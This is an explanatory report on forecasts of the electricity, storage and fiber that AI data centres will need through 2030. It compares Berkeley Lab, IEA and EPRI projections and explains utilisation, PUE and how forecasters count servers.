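# AI and the Demand for Data-Centre Storage, Power and Fiber: Projections from 2023 to 2030

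## What do the forecasts measure?

A data centre is a building or campus of computers, with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Companies have run data centres for decades to host websites, business software and files. A growing share of new data centres serves artificial intelligence (AI). AI models run on accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI data centre mainly houses servers that contain these chips.

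Data centres need a great deal of electricity, storage devices, and optical fiber to carry data inside and between buildings. Since 2023, government laboratories, utilities, banks and market-research firms have published forecasts of these needs, most running to about 2030. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of global demand. Other forecasters count gigawatts of grid connections, exabytes of disk storage or miles of fiber, and many apparent disagreements between forecasts arise because they use different units.

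### One job through a data centre

Suppose someone pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The request travels over optical fiber to a data centre, where routers and switches pass it to a server that has room for it. The server has general-purpose processors and, for AI work, several accelerators. The model, a very large file of numbers, has already been loaded from storage into the memory beside the accelerators. A big model is split across many accelerators, which exchange partial results over short, fast network links as they produce each word. The answer goes back out over fiber, and the operator may save the conversation on a disk or solid-state drive.

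Engineers call this everyday use of a finished model "inference". Training, which produces the model, uses the same equipment differently. Thousands of accelerators may process a huge dataset for weeks, exchanging results as they go, and the operator regularly saves copies of the half-trained model so that a fault does not ruin the run.

Nearly all the electricity the computers use becomes heat, which fans, chillers or pipes of liquid must remove. Batteries keep the machines running during a power cut until backup generators start. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers use about 60% of a modern site's electricity, storage about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling takes about 7% in efficient "hyperscale" sites, the giant ones run by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and over 30% in the less efficient sites that ordinary businesses run for themselves. Because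 storage and networks use so little of the power, an electricity forecast is almost no help in estimating how many drives or how much fiber a site will need, and those have to be counted separately.

### Energy, power and capacity

Power is the rate at which a site can draw electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and forecasters state annual energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). The IEA cites Google's 2025 figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini model. One terawatt-hour would be enough for about four trillion such prompts, though some newer kinds of task use hundreds or thousands of times more energy each.

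A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running without pause uses 8.76 TWh. Real sites average well below their limit. The ratio of the average power drawn to the capacity built or requested is the capacity utilisation, and at 50% the sum is:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 = 4,380 gigawatt-hours, or about 4.4 TWh a year.

Forecasts of energy use can also be converted into capacity. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory convert their central estimate for 2030, 649 TWh, into 148 GW of grid connections by assuming 50% utilisation. They attribute the low utilisation to spare equipment and maintenance. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often request oversized connections at the start. At 70% utilisation, the 2030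 estimate would convert to 106 GW. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues warn that utilisation is poorly documented, so any conversion between TWh and GW is uncertain.

"Capacity" itself has several meanings. Take an invented site:

- Its servers, drives and switches have a combined maximum rating of 60 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt). This is its installed IT capacity.
- Cooling and other support equipment can draw another 20 MW, which makes the total installed capacity 80 MW.
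- The building could support 70 MW of computing equipment once full. Berkeley Lab calls this the nameplate capacity.
- The developer has asked the utility for a 100 MW connection, to leave a margin.
- On average over the year, the whole site draws 50 MW.

This data centre could fairly be described in a press release as 60, 70, 80 or 100 MW, but its electricity use is 0.44 TWh a year in every case. Its capacity utilisation is 50% of the grid connection or 63% of total installed capacity. The two main electricity models both arrive at a utilisation of roughly half, but the figures are not directly comparable because the IEA divides by total installed capacity and Smith and colleagues divide by the grid connection.

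Load factor, a different measure, is a site's average demand divided by the highest demand it has reached. Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* gives the example of a site with a 90% load factor that runs at only about 72% of its true capacity. Both figures are correct if the site's peak demand is 80% of its capacity. A utility that treats the 90% as a share of the site's connection and plans for that much demand will build too much.

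Energy use can also rise without any increase in capacity. In one Berkeley Lab calculation, AI servers work harder and draw more electricity while idle, which raises 2030 consumption from 649 to 782 TWh. The installed machines and the 148 GW of connections stay the same, so utilisation rises from 50% to about 60%. Power lines and power stations have to cover peak demand, measured in gigawatts, while fuel use and emissions depend on total consumption, measured in terawatt-hours.

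Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the overhead as a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the computers in the invented site average 40 MW of the 50 MW total, the PUE is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, so every unit of electricity for computing needs another quarter of a unit for cooling and other overhead. According to the IEA, the best hyperscale sites have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, and older or business-run sites have one of 1.5 to 1.7. A low PUE doesn't prove that the computing is useful, since idle servers count as computing equipment too.

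The IEA estimates for 2023 show how these measures describe one and the same set of buildings:

| 2023 | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 360 TWh | 154 TWh |
| Part used by computing equipment | 252 TWh | 117 TWh |
| PUE | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Total installed capacity | 83 GW | 35 GW |
| Installed IT capacity | 57 GW | 26 GW |
| Utilisation of total installed capacity | 49% | 51% |

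Most American forecasts start from a higher number. In December 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) announced Berkeley Lab's estimate that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues now estimate 192 TWh for 2024 after growth of 14%, which implies a slightly lower 2023 figure of about 168 TWh. The main reasons for the revision are lower reported GPU shipments and new assumptions about how much power servers draw during inference.

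Estimates for a year long past still range from 154 to 176 TWh. Berkeley Lab and the IEA both calculate consumption from equipment shipments rather than from national metering. Their totals for 2024 are close, but they disagree about how much of the electricity the computers use. Berkeley Lab estimates a total of 192 TWh with an average PUE of 1.45, which leaves about 132 TWh for the computers. The IEA's total is lower, at 183 TWh, but its PUE of 1.32 leaves more for the computers, 139 TWh. The starting point for US electricity is accurate to perhaps 10% either way, and it is by far the best known of the forecasts' starting points.

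### Data created, data kept and drives sold

Storage forecasts use exabytes (EB, a million terabytes) and zettabytes (ZB, a thousand exabytes), but forecasts in the same unit can measure quantities of very different sizes. The market-research firm IDC publishes an annual estimate, called the DataSphere, of the data that the world creates, captures, replicates and consumes in a year. Very little of this data is kept; video calls and film streams, for example, generate data that nobody saves. StorageNewsletter's *Storage Capacity More Than Doubling WW by 2023 at 12ZB*, a trade-press account of an older IDC forecast, put the share saved for any length of time at 1–2%. A forecast that AI will multiply the world's data is therefore of little use for predicting demand for disk drives without an estimate of how much of the new data is worth keeping.

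IDC's second measure, the StorageSphere, covers the devices themselves. It is the worldwide installed base of storage capacity, meaning all the capacity in service at a given time. Some of that capacity is always empty, so IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2023-2027* (2023) gives separate figures for the capacity installed, the data stored on it and the room left.

Shipments are the devices that manufacturers deliver in one year. The link between the two is the one Smith and colleagues use for servers:

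installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments − retirements.

If drives last five years and manufacturers ship 100 EB every year, the installed base settles at 500 EB. If shipments then double to 200 EB while 100 EB of old drives retire, the base grows to 600 EB. A manufacturer can therefore correctly report 100% growth in a year when the world's storage grew by 20%.

Hard-drive shipments are the firmest starting figure for 2023 because the market-research firm Trendfocus counts them every quarter. Shipments fell from 237 EB in the first quarter (StorageNewsletter, *1Q23 HDD Capacity Lifts 5% Q/Q to 237EB*, 2023) to 189 EB in the second (StorageNewsletter, *2CQ23 HDD Capacity Shipped Plunges 20% Q/Q to 189EB*, 2023). They then partly recovered, to 196 EB in the third (StorageNewsletter, *WW HDD Units Fall 8% Q/Q to 29 Million in 3CQ23*, 2023) and 214 EB in the fourth (StorageNewsletter,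 *4Q23 HDD Capacity Rises 9% Q/Q to 214EB*, 2024). The total for the year was about 836 EB.

The counts cover only three manufacturers, Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital, so the total is fairly easy to track. But it includes drives for home computers and security cameras and leaves out solid-state drives. Nearline drives, the high-capacity disks that data centres use for bulk storage, made up roughly 600 EB of the total. That figure is less certain because it relies on a preliminary estimate in StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Flat at 31-32 Million in 3Q23* (2023) for the middle of the year. Growth rates measured from 2023 also look steep because that year was a slump.

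The installed base is much harder to determine. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* cites 7.9 ZB for all storage worldwide in 2021. *Forecast Analysis*, a study from the research firm Gartner (Kim, Unsworth and colleagues, 2024), puts "data center storage capacity" at just over 1 ZB in 2024. That phrase could mean shipments or installed base. The size of the figure suggests a year's shipments, but a reader who took it for the installed base would conclude that data centres hold only a small share of the world's data.

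### Route miles, fiber miles and bandwidth

An optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light, and a cable bundles many strands together. A route mile is one mile of the path along which a crew has to bury or hang cable. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, so a 50-mile link built with an 864-strand cable contains 43,200 fiber miles. Construction costs and permits depend mostly on the route, while demand for glass depends on fiber miles. A network company that replaces a cable with one that has many more strands along the same path adds many fiber miles but no route miles.

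Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and it depends as much on the equipment at each end as on the fiber. That equipment includes transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Replacing a pair of 400-gigabit transceivers with 800-gigabit ones doubles the link's bandwidth without adding fiber. A forecast of network traffic is therefore a poor guide to fiber sales unless it also allows for better transceivers.

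The starting figure for networks is the weakest of the three. Smith and colleagues attribute 4.5% of US data-centre electricity in 2024, or about 9 TWh, to network equipment, meaning switches and similar devices inside the buildings. The IEA draws the same boundary and says it excludes the network that links data centres to each other and to their users. Neither study counts fiber miles, and the available estimates come largely from suppliers and market-research firms. A percentage growth rate for fiber means little unless its publisher states the base, the type of mile and whether the count includes fiber outside the building.

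### Forecasts, scenarios and lists of projects

A forecast describes what will probably happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, which need not be the most likely ones. Most serious electricity studies combine the two. The IEA treats its Base Case as its central projection and has three alternatives: Lift-Off, with faster adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks; Headwinds, with slower adoption and delays; and High Efficiency, in which people use as much AI as in the Base Case but each task needs less electricity.

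Smith and colleagues likewise have a central Reference Case and four scenarios that each change certain assumptions, for instance by having accelerators last four years instead of five. Their widest range comes from pushing every uncertain assumption in the same direction at once. They call this a stress test and consider it unlikely that all of them would reach their extremes together. News reports that quote only the top of such a range present a stress test as a prediction. Even the full range does not account for technical breakthroughs or shortages of grid power.

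A pipeline is a list of announced projects, not a forecast or a scenario. For electricity, the most important pipeline is the connection queue, which lists projects that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. In Texas, the queue of large users stood at 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it data centres. According to the IEA, it passed 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. If developers built all the projects and ran them at an average of 50% of capacity, they would consume about 1,000 TWh a year, twice what all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of such projects to go ahead.

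Headlines also tend to confuse AI data centres with data centres as a whole. The IEA estimates that electricity use in 2025 grew 17% across all data centres and 50% in AI-focused ones, so quoting the second rate for the whole industry roughly triples its apparent growth. Studies also define AI differently, which means their "AI shares" are not directly comparable. The IEA counts whole buildings that hold large numbers of accelerators, including the cooling, while Berkeley Lab counts AI servers wherever they are and puts cooling in a separate category. Both definitions cover much more than frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the computing needed to train and run them. They include the electricity accelerators use to rank advertisements, recommend videos and run small, cheap models.

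## How is a forecast of data-centre electricity made?

Most governments publish no statistics on the electricity that data centres use, so forecasters have to estimate current use before they can project future use. Some count equipment. Others extrapolate from past growth, convert spending or chip production into power, or add up the projects that developers have announced. Many combine these methods, each of which can produce different errors.

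### The main methods

A bottom-up model multiplies the number of devices by the power each draws. Its great advantage is that it shows what causes growth, because a forecaster can change the number of chips or the efficiency of the cooling and see how the total changes. But it needs a lot of data, much of which belongs to market-research firms. Mytton and Ashtine (2022), in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, examined 46 publications from 2007 to 2021 and found that 43% cited IDC, one of these firms. Outsiders can rarely check such figures without paying for them, and two bottom-up models may agree only because they use the same purchased data.

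Measured totals provide a partial check. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and compiled energy data from 60 of the largest operators. From the company data, it estimated that the world's data centres used 300–380 TWh in 2023, which includes the IEA's figure of 360 TWh. Such totals are good evidence of past use, but they are a poor basis for a forecast by themselves because they don't show how much of the electricity went to AI chips, older servers or cooling.

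Extrapolation is much simpler. The forecaster applies a growth rate to a starting figure. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, started from 152 TWh for US data centres in 2023 and applied rates of 3.7% to 15% a year. The lowest rate gives about 200 TWh in 2030 and the highest about 405 TWh, and the method offers no basis for choosing between them. Other studies tie electricity use to internet traffic, which overstates growth if equipment efficiency improves faster than the forecaster expects.

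Kamiya and Coroamă also rated the studies for quality. The global studies they rated lowest, all of them extrapolations, estimated electricity use in 2023 at 480 to 2,000 TWh, compared with 210 to 440 TWh for those they rated high. The ratings are the reviewers' own judgement, and the choice of method was one of their criteria, so extrapolations could be expected to score badly. That criterion does not so easily explain the fourfold spread among the lowest-rated estimates.

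A third method starts from money or chips. Kamiya and Coroamă take Nvidia's B200 accelerator, which has a maximum power of 1 kW, and assume a price of $30,000. Using 100 TWh in a year would require 11.4 million of these chips running continuously at full power, at a cost of about $340 billion. On this basis, they dismiss forecasts of 700–900 TWh for AI worldwide in 2030, which would require more than $2 trillion of chips.

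They call the calculation an upper bound because real chips don't run at full power all year. But it also leaves out the electricity for cooling, networks and the rest of the server. The research group Epoch AI allows for these by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, and estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. With the same multiplier, the 11.4 million B200s would need 28.5 GW, and would use 100 TWh in a year if they averaged 40% of that. The calculation therefore isn't a true upper bound, and its answer may be about right only because the two omissions cancel out.

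The number of chips is uncertain too. Companies rarely disclose how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Nvidia and its rival AMD. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, starts instead from the capacity of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to package AI chips with their memory. Analysts broadly agree on that capacity, so it is a more reliable starting point than sales, but it doesn't show which country the chips will go to or how heavily they will be used.

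Finally, a forecaster can add up construction projects. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses data for each state on data centres in operation, under construction and announced, and assumes that a fraction of the projects will be running by 2030. The Low scenario, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), includes most sites under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The Medium scenario includes everything under construction, 75% of advanced plans and 10% of early ones. This change in assumptions alone raises data centres' share of US electricity in 2030 from 9% to 13%, and the share reaches 17% in the High scenario.

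The completion rates are the weak point. Developers may also ask several utilities to connect the same project, while sites that nobody has proposed yet are missing from the list. EPRI itself warns against reading announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand. One clear advantage of project lists is that every project has a location. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, considers Berkeley Lab's bottom-up model the best technical baseline for US demand, but finds the IEA's global version of it less useful for seeing where local grids will come under strain.

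### Counting the servers

The Berkeley Lab study by Smith and colleagues came out in June 2026 but is called the "2025 Update" because it revises Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) with information available up to late 2025. It multiplies the number of machines in service by their average power, the 8,760 hours in a year and the PUE. Most of the work goes into estimating the number of machines and their average power.

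Smith and colleagues start with estimates of server shipments to the United States, which they buy from IDC. Shipments were 5.9 million in 2024 and are projected to be 9.1 million in 2028. IDC's server forecast stops in 2029, so they extend its growth rates, which gives 10.6 million in 2030. A separate IDC forecast covers the accelerators inside the servers, which increase from just over seven million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. About a quarter of these are ASICs, custom chips that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use. The lab's 2024 report counted only GPUs.

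Analysts derive the chip figures from factory output, memory production, manufacturers' reports, and sales revenue divided by an estimated average price. A bottom-up model therefore depends on the same uncertain conversions as the forecasts based on spending. Orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so the figures for 2029 and 2030 are much less certain than those for 2026.

Some of IDC's recent forecasts for 2030 contain only half as many accelerators as its earlier ones, although between mid-2025 and December 2025 it raised its revenue forecast. Buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. To avoid guessing the design of each future model, IDC counts high-end GPUs in units of an existing one, Nvidia's B300, according to how much silicon they contain. A future chip with twice the silicon would count as two B300s. Power rises roughly in line with the area of silicon,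 so this is a reasonable way to forecast electricity use, but it means the number of "chips" in the forecast is partly a measure of silicon rather than a count of physical chips.

Another input, the figure for custom chips, probably makes the total too high. IDC uses its worldwide figure as its US figure, and Smith and colleagues do the same for lack of better data. But Google rents out its TPUs, which are custom chips, in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Taiwan and elsewhere outside the US. Nobody has published enough information to say how large the error is.

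The next step is to estimate the number of servers in use from shipments. Smith and colleagues assume that accelerated servers last five years on average, so those shipped in 2025 are dropped from the count in 2030. The 2024 fleet had 30.9 million servers, of which 4.2 million contained accelerators. The forecast for 2030 is nearly 19 million AI servers in use, or almost 40% of all servers.

IDC and another research firm, Omdia, report that servers now in use typically last five years. Other evidence is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite one press report in which an unnamed Google architect expected data-centre GPUs to last one to three years, and another in which Google claimed "100% utilization" of eight-year-old TPUs. In the model, a shorter lifetime reduces electricity use because companies buy the same number of servers each year and fewer old ones remain switched on. If operators bought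 extra servers to replace the ones that failed, much of this reduction would disappear.

### From rated power to average power

A server's rated power is the figure on the manufacturer's specification sheet, usually the sum of its components' maximum power. Servers rarely reach it. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and a rated power of 10.2 kW drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model, and 4.68 kW in a less demanding run. Part of the reason is that GPUs wait for one another. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the power of eight linked servers dropped at regular intervals as they trained a larger model together.

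From measurements of this kind, Berkeley Lab's 2024 report concluded that demanding training jobs use 74–78% of rated power. It settled on 70% to allow for lighter work. This is the "operational power fraction". In Appendix 2 of the 2025 Update it is a symbol without a value, but Smith and colleagues state that they kept earlier methods and assumptions unless they describe a change. They then calculate:

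average power = operational power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation here means how hard a server's processors work over the year, as a percentage of their maximum. It is not the capacity utilisation of a site. For a server with a rated power of 10 kW, operational power is 7 kW, and the formula gives these results:

| 10 kW server | Active part | Idle part | Average power |
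|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Reference Case: 20% utilisation, idle power 20% of rated | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 kW | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 kW | 3.0 kW |
| Inference, high case: 30% utilisation, idle power 30% of rated | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 kW | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 kW | 4.2 kW |
| Training: 80% utilisation, idle power 20% of rated | 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 kW | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 kW | 6.0 kW |

In the Reference Case, a server used for training consumes twice as much electricity as an identical server used for inference. The inference server consumes more than half of its electricity while idle, so the average power draw depends heavily on idle power. Raising idle power alone to 30% adds 0.8 kW to the average, while raising utilisation to 30% adds 0.5 kW.

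The same arithmetic applies to the whole fleet of AI servers. Smith and colleagues assume that training accounts for about 20% of AI server power in 2030, down from 35% in 2024. This gives an average utilisation of 32% and an average power of 36% of rated power. In the high case, utilisation rises to 40% and power to 46% of rated power. Power is therefore 28% higher, which matches the figure Smith and colleagues report and suggests that they still use 70% for the operational fraction.

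There is little evidence for the utilisation of inference servers. The 2024 report assumed 40%, based on conversations with industry experts. Experts have since told the lab that the true level is much lower, because operators need enough servers for the busiest moments and many are lightly used the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues now use a figure that rises to 20% by 2030. Several experts agreed that utilisation is lower than first assumed, but no verifiable data confirm it. In the example, reducing the assumed utilisation from 40% to 20% cuts the server's average power by a quarter, from 4.0 to 3.0 kW.

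Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured an H100 server drawing about 18% of its rated power when idle, which the model rounds to 20%. Commercial operators may run their servers differently. Industry experts suggested to the lab that idle power could reach 50% of rated power at sites that keep their machines in a more active state to answer users quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the 20% figure but did not confirm that it holds once customers manage the equipment themselves.

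At 50%, the inference server in the example would average 5.4 kW, nearly as much as the training server. The highest scenario uses only 30%.

The operational power fraction is better supported, although the measurements come from training jobs on H100s and the model also applies them to newer chips and to inference. The 2024 report used a range of 60% to 80%, which Smith and colleagues dropped because they consider the data reliable. Raising or lowering the fraction by 10 percentage points would change the example inference server's average power by only 0.2 kW and the training server's by 0.8 kW.

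### Storage, network equipment and cooling

For storage, the lab converts shipments in terabytes into a number of drives and assumes an average power draw of about 6.4 watts for a hard drive in 2025 and 11 watts for a flash drive. For networks, it counts the ports on ordinary switches and adds 700 watts for each InfiniBand switch, a type that links AI servers at high speed. Smith and colleagues took these assumptions from the 2024 report and extended them to 2030. As a check, they compared the resulting shares of electricity with Omdia's estimates, which were very similar. This comparison would not reveal an error that both models share.

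The lab estimates the PUE by simulating how different cooling systems perform in different climates, and uses sales data and expert advice to estimate how common each system is. AI sites, which use liquid cooling, have an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030. The national average falls further, from 1.45 to 1.36, mainly because these efficient sites make up a growing share of the total.

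In the Reference Case, AI servers use 55% of all data-centre electricity in 2030 and conventional servers about 10%. Cooling and other infrastructure use about 26%, down from 31% in 2024, and storage and network equipment together use around 8%. The AI servers use about 357 TWh, an average of roughly 2.1 kW for each of nearly 19 million machines. This is lower than in the 10 kW example because the typical AI server in 2030 has four GPUs, and some have no accelerator at all.

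### The results for 2030

The four scenarios and the combined stress test compare with the Reference Case as follows:

| Case | What changes | Electricity in 2030 | Difference | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 TWh | – | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −10.8% | 10.5% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% | 12.1% |
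| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% | 10.7% |
| High Inference Energy | Inference utilisation 30%, idle power 30% | 782 TWh | +20.6% | 14.2% |
| All low assumptions | Also lower training utilisation | 521 TWh | −19.6% | 9.5% |
| All high assumptions | Also higher training utilisation and a longer lifetime | 843 TWh | +29.9% | 15.3% |

The percentages in the last column depend on a second forecast, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. NERC's figures imply that all other US electricity demand will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If that other demand did not grow, 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total instead of 11.8%. Data centres' electricity use more than triples in the forecast, from 192 to 649 TWh, while their share of the total more than doubles, from 4.7% to 11.8%. The headline of Marshall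 (2026), *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, refers to a doubling of electricity use rather than of the share.

The largest effect in the table comes from inference, where the lab relies most on expert opinion. The chip-shipment cases show smaller effects, but their range may be too narrow. In early 2025 the IEA used a broadly similar method and projected only about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues cite the gap of more than 200 TWh as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to shipment assumptions. By comparison, their own 15% cut in accelerators removes 71 TWh.

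No one knows the probability that the 521–843 TWh range contains the right answer. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the spread between published forecasts reflects different assumptions and is not a statistical confidence interval. The lab's range is also lopsided because it allows inference utilisation and idle power to be higher than in the Reference Case but not lower, even though no one has verified the utilisation figure.

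Besides grid shortages and technical breakthroughs, Smith and colleagues leave out sudden market changes, new regulation and supply-chain trouble, because they could only guess how large the effects would be. A much more efficient chip or model might reduce electricity use, or make AI cheap enough that people use far more of it. The lab expects the second effect to be larger for ordinary improvements, because demand for computing grows faster than the amount of computing new chips can do per unit of energy.

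Accounting for grid limits would mostly lower the total. The model counts a server's electricity use once the shipment data place it in the installed base, regardless of whether its building has a power connection. Utilities would have to add an average of 17.4 GW of connections every year from 2024 to 2030 to reach the 148 GW that the Reference Case implies at 50% capacity utilisation, unless some data centres build their own power plants instead of using the grid.

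## How much electricity will data centres use by 2030?

The International Energy Agency counts servers in much the same way as Berkeley Lab, but for the whole world. It has published three projections for 2030 since April 2025, and in all of them data centres use about twice as much electricity as in 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity. Some forecasts for single countries are too high to be consistent with the agency's world total.

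### From 945 to 1,000 terawatt-hours

In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. That is slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption, according to the report as quoted in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later the IEA gave the 2030 figure as 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The 950 TWh figure is the same projection rounded, since the later report's data tables still list 945 TWh.

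The International Energy Agency changed its projection in November 2026 in the *World Energy Outlook*, its main annual report. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the new figure as roughly 1,000 TWh. This figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on energy policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed.

| Published | Case or scenario | Electricity in 2030 | Installed capacity in 2030 |
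|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Base Case | 945 TWh | – |
| April 2025 | Lift-Off | about 1,250 TWh (three times 2024) | – |
| April 2026 | Headwinds | 833 TWh | 200 GW |
| April 2026 | High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 205 GW |
| April 2026 | Base Case | 945 TWh | 226 GW |
| April 2026 | Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 241 GW |
| November 2026 | Stated Policies | about 1,000 TWh | about 240 GW |

The November figures for the Stated Policies Scenario are almost identical to those of the April 2026 Lift-Off Case, the agency's fast-growth alternative. The two have different assumptions, so the match doesn't prove the agency now expects everything in Lift-Off to happen. Still, the figure newspapers now quote as the agency's outlook was the top of its range in April.

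Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the world has 120 GW of data-centre capacity of all types and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, for a total of 240 GW. Nearly 80% of the existing capacity is in China, the European Union and the United States, according to a summary on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026). Using 1,000 TWh a year with 240 GW of capacity implies 48% utilisation, the same as in the April 2026 Base Case. The higher projection therefore comes from more equipment rather than heavier use.

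AI accounts for most of the growth. More than three-quarters of the new capacity would power AI servers, according to Portfolio, and Asianet Newsable attributes about 75% of the increase in electricity use to AI-optimised sites. Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* puts these sites' extra consumption at 350 TWh a year.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. An increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh is 515 TWh, and 350 TWh is only 68% of that. It would be three-quarters if consumption started at about 530 TWh. The agency may be measuring from a later year or a revised estimate, or the figures may be heavily rounded. The April 2026 projection gives a similar share of 65–70%, with AI-focused sites growing from about 150 to 465 TWh.

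Forecasts of how fast AI's electricity use will grow also depend on the starting year. NS Energy's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the April 2025 report, has demand from AI-optimised data centres "more than quadrupling" by 2030. In the 2026 report it "more than triples". Demand from these sites grew by 50% in 2025, so tripling from the 2025 level would bring it to about four and a half times the 2024 level, which is no lower than the earlier forecast.

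*Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides from the agency, shows that electricity use by conventional data centres also rises, by 40% between 2025 and 2030. Even without AI sites, data centres would need well over 100 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025.

Some press figures don't measure what their wording suggests. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* gives "global datacentre capacity" as 17 GW and, a paragraph later, as 120 GW. The 17 GW figure covers only 93 large AI sites that the agency tracks by satellite. Rediff reports that AI server shipments have risen 18-fold since 2020, but Asianet Newsable applies the 18-fold rise to the stock of servers in use.

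### Why the central projection has moved so little

Between the two April reports, spending on data centres rose much faster than the projection did. Large cloud companies have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 75% in one year, according to the IEA. The agency kept its Base Case unchanged because it expects shortages of equipment, power and money to slow construction in the near term.

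The scarcest component inside the servers is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator. Leading GPU systems held less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should hold more than 1,000 by 2027. Making each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production.

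Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. In the Base Case, the industry adds about 20 GW a year by 2030, not counting cooling. The production limit is good evidence against a much higher total in the next year or two, but weaker evidence about 2029 or 2030, when the new memory factories will be running.

Financing also limits growth. A cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. At 48% utilisation, adding 100 TWh of annual consumption takes about 24 GW, which would cost roughly $1 trillion. The Base Case already requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than the companies can fund themselves. Consumption a few hundred terawatt-hours above the Base Case would require trillions more from lenders and shareholders.

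Grid connections, transformers and gas turbines are also slow to arrive. Asianet Newsable quotes the November report as saying that bottlenecks "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption". The agency has still raised that outlook by about 55 TWh since April.

The four cases from April 2026 are also closer together than the uncertainty justifies. They span 175 TWh worldwide, while Berkeley Lab's stress test spans 322 TWh for the United States alone. The agency lowered its Lift-Off Case from about 1,250 to 1,008 TWh in a year because it judged that physical limits rule out very fast growth before 2030. Its cases spread out again after 2030, ranging from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035, but it calls the 2035 figures exploratory.

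### Forecasts that cannot all be right

National forecasts for 2030 differ much more than the agency's successive world totals do:

| Forecast | Published | Region | Method | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, via Euronews | November 2026 | World | Server shipments, limited by bottlenecks | about 1,000 TWh |
| IEA | April 2025 | United States | Server shipments, limited by bottlenecks | about 430 TWh |
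| Berkeley Lab | June 2026 | United States | Server shipments, no grid limits | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI | February 2026 | United States | Project lists and assumed completion rates | roughly 390–800 TWh |
| IEA | April 2026 | China | Server shipments, limited by bottlenecks | 277 TWh |
| Industry report | – | China | – | 774 TWh |
| IEA | April 2026 | Europe | Server shipments, limited by bottlenecks | 114 TWh |

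All the rows are meant to cover all data centres, not only those built for AI. EPRI's range includes both of the other US figures, so it can't be used to choose between them.

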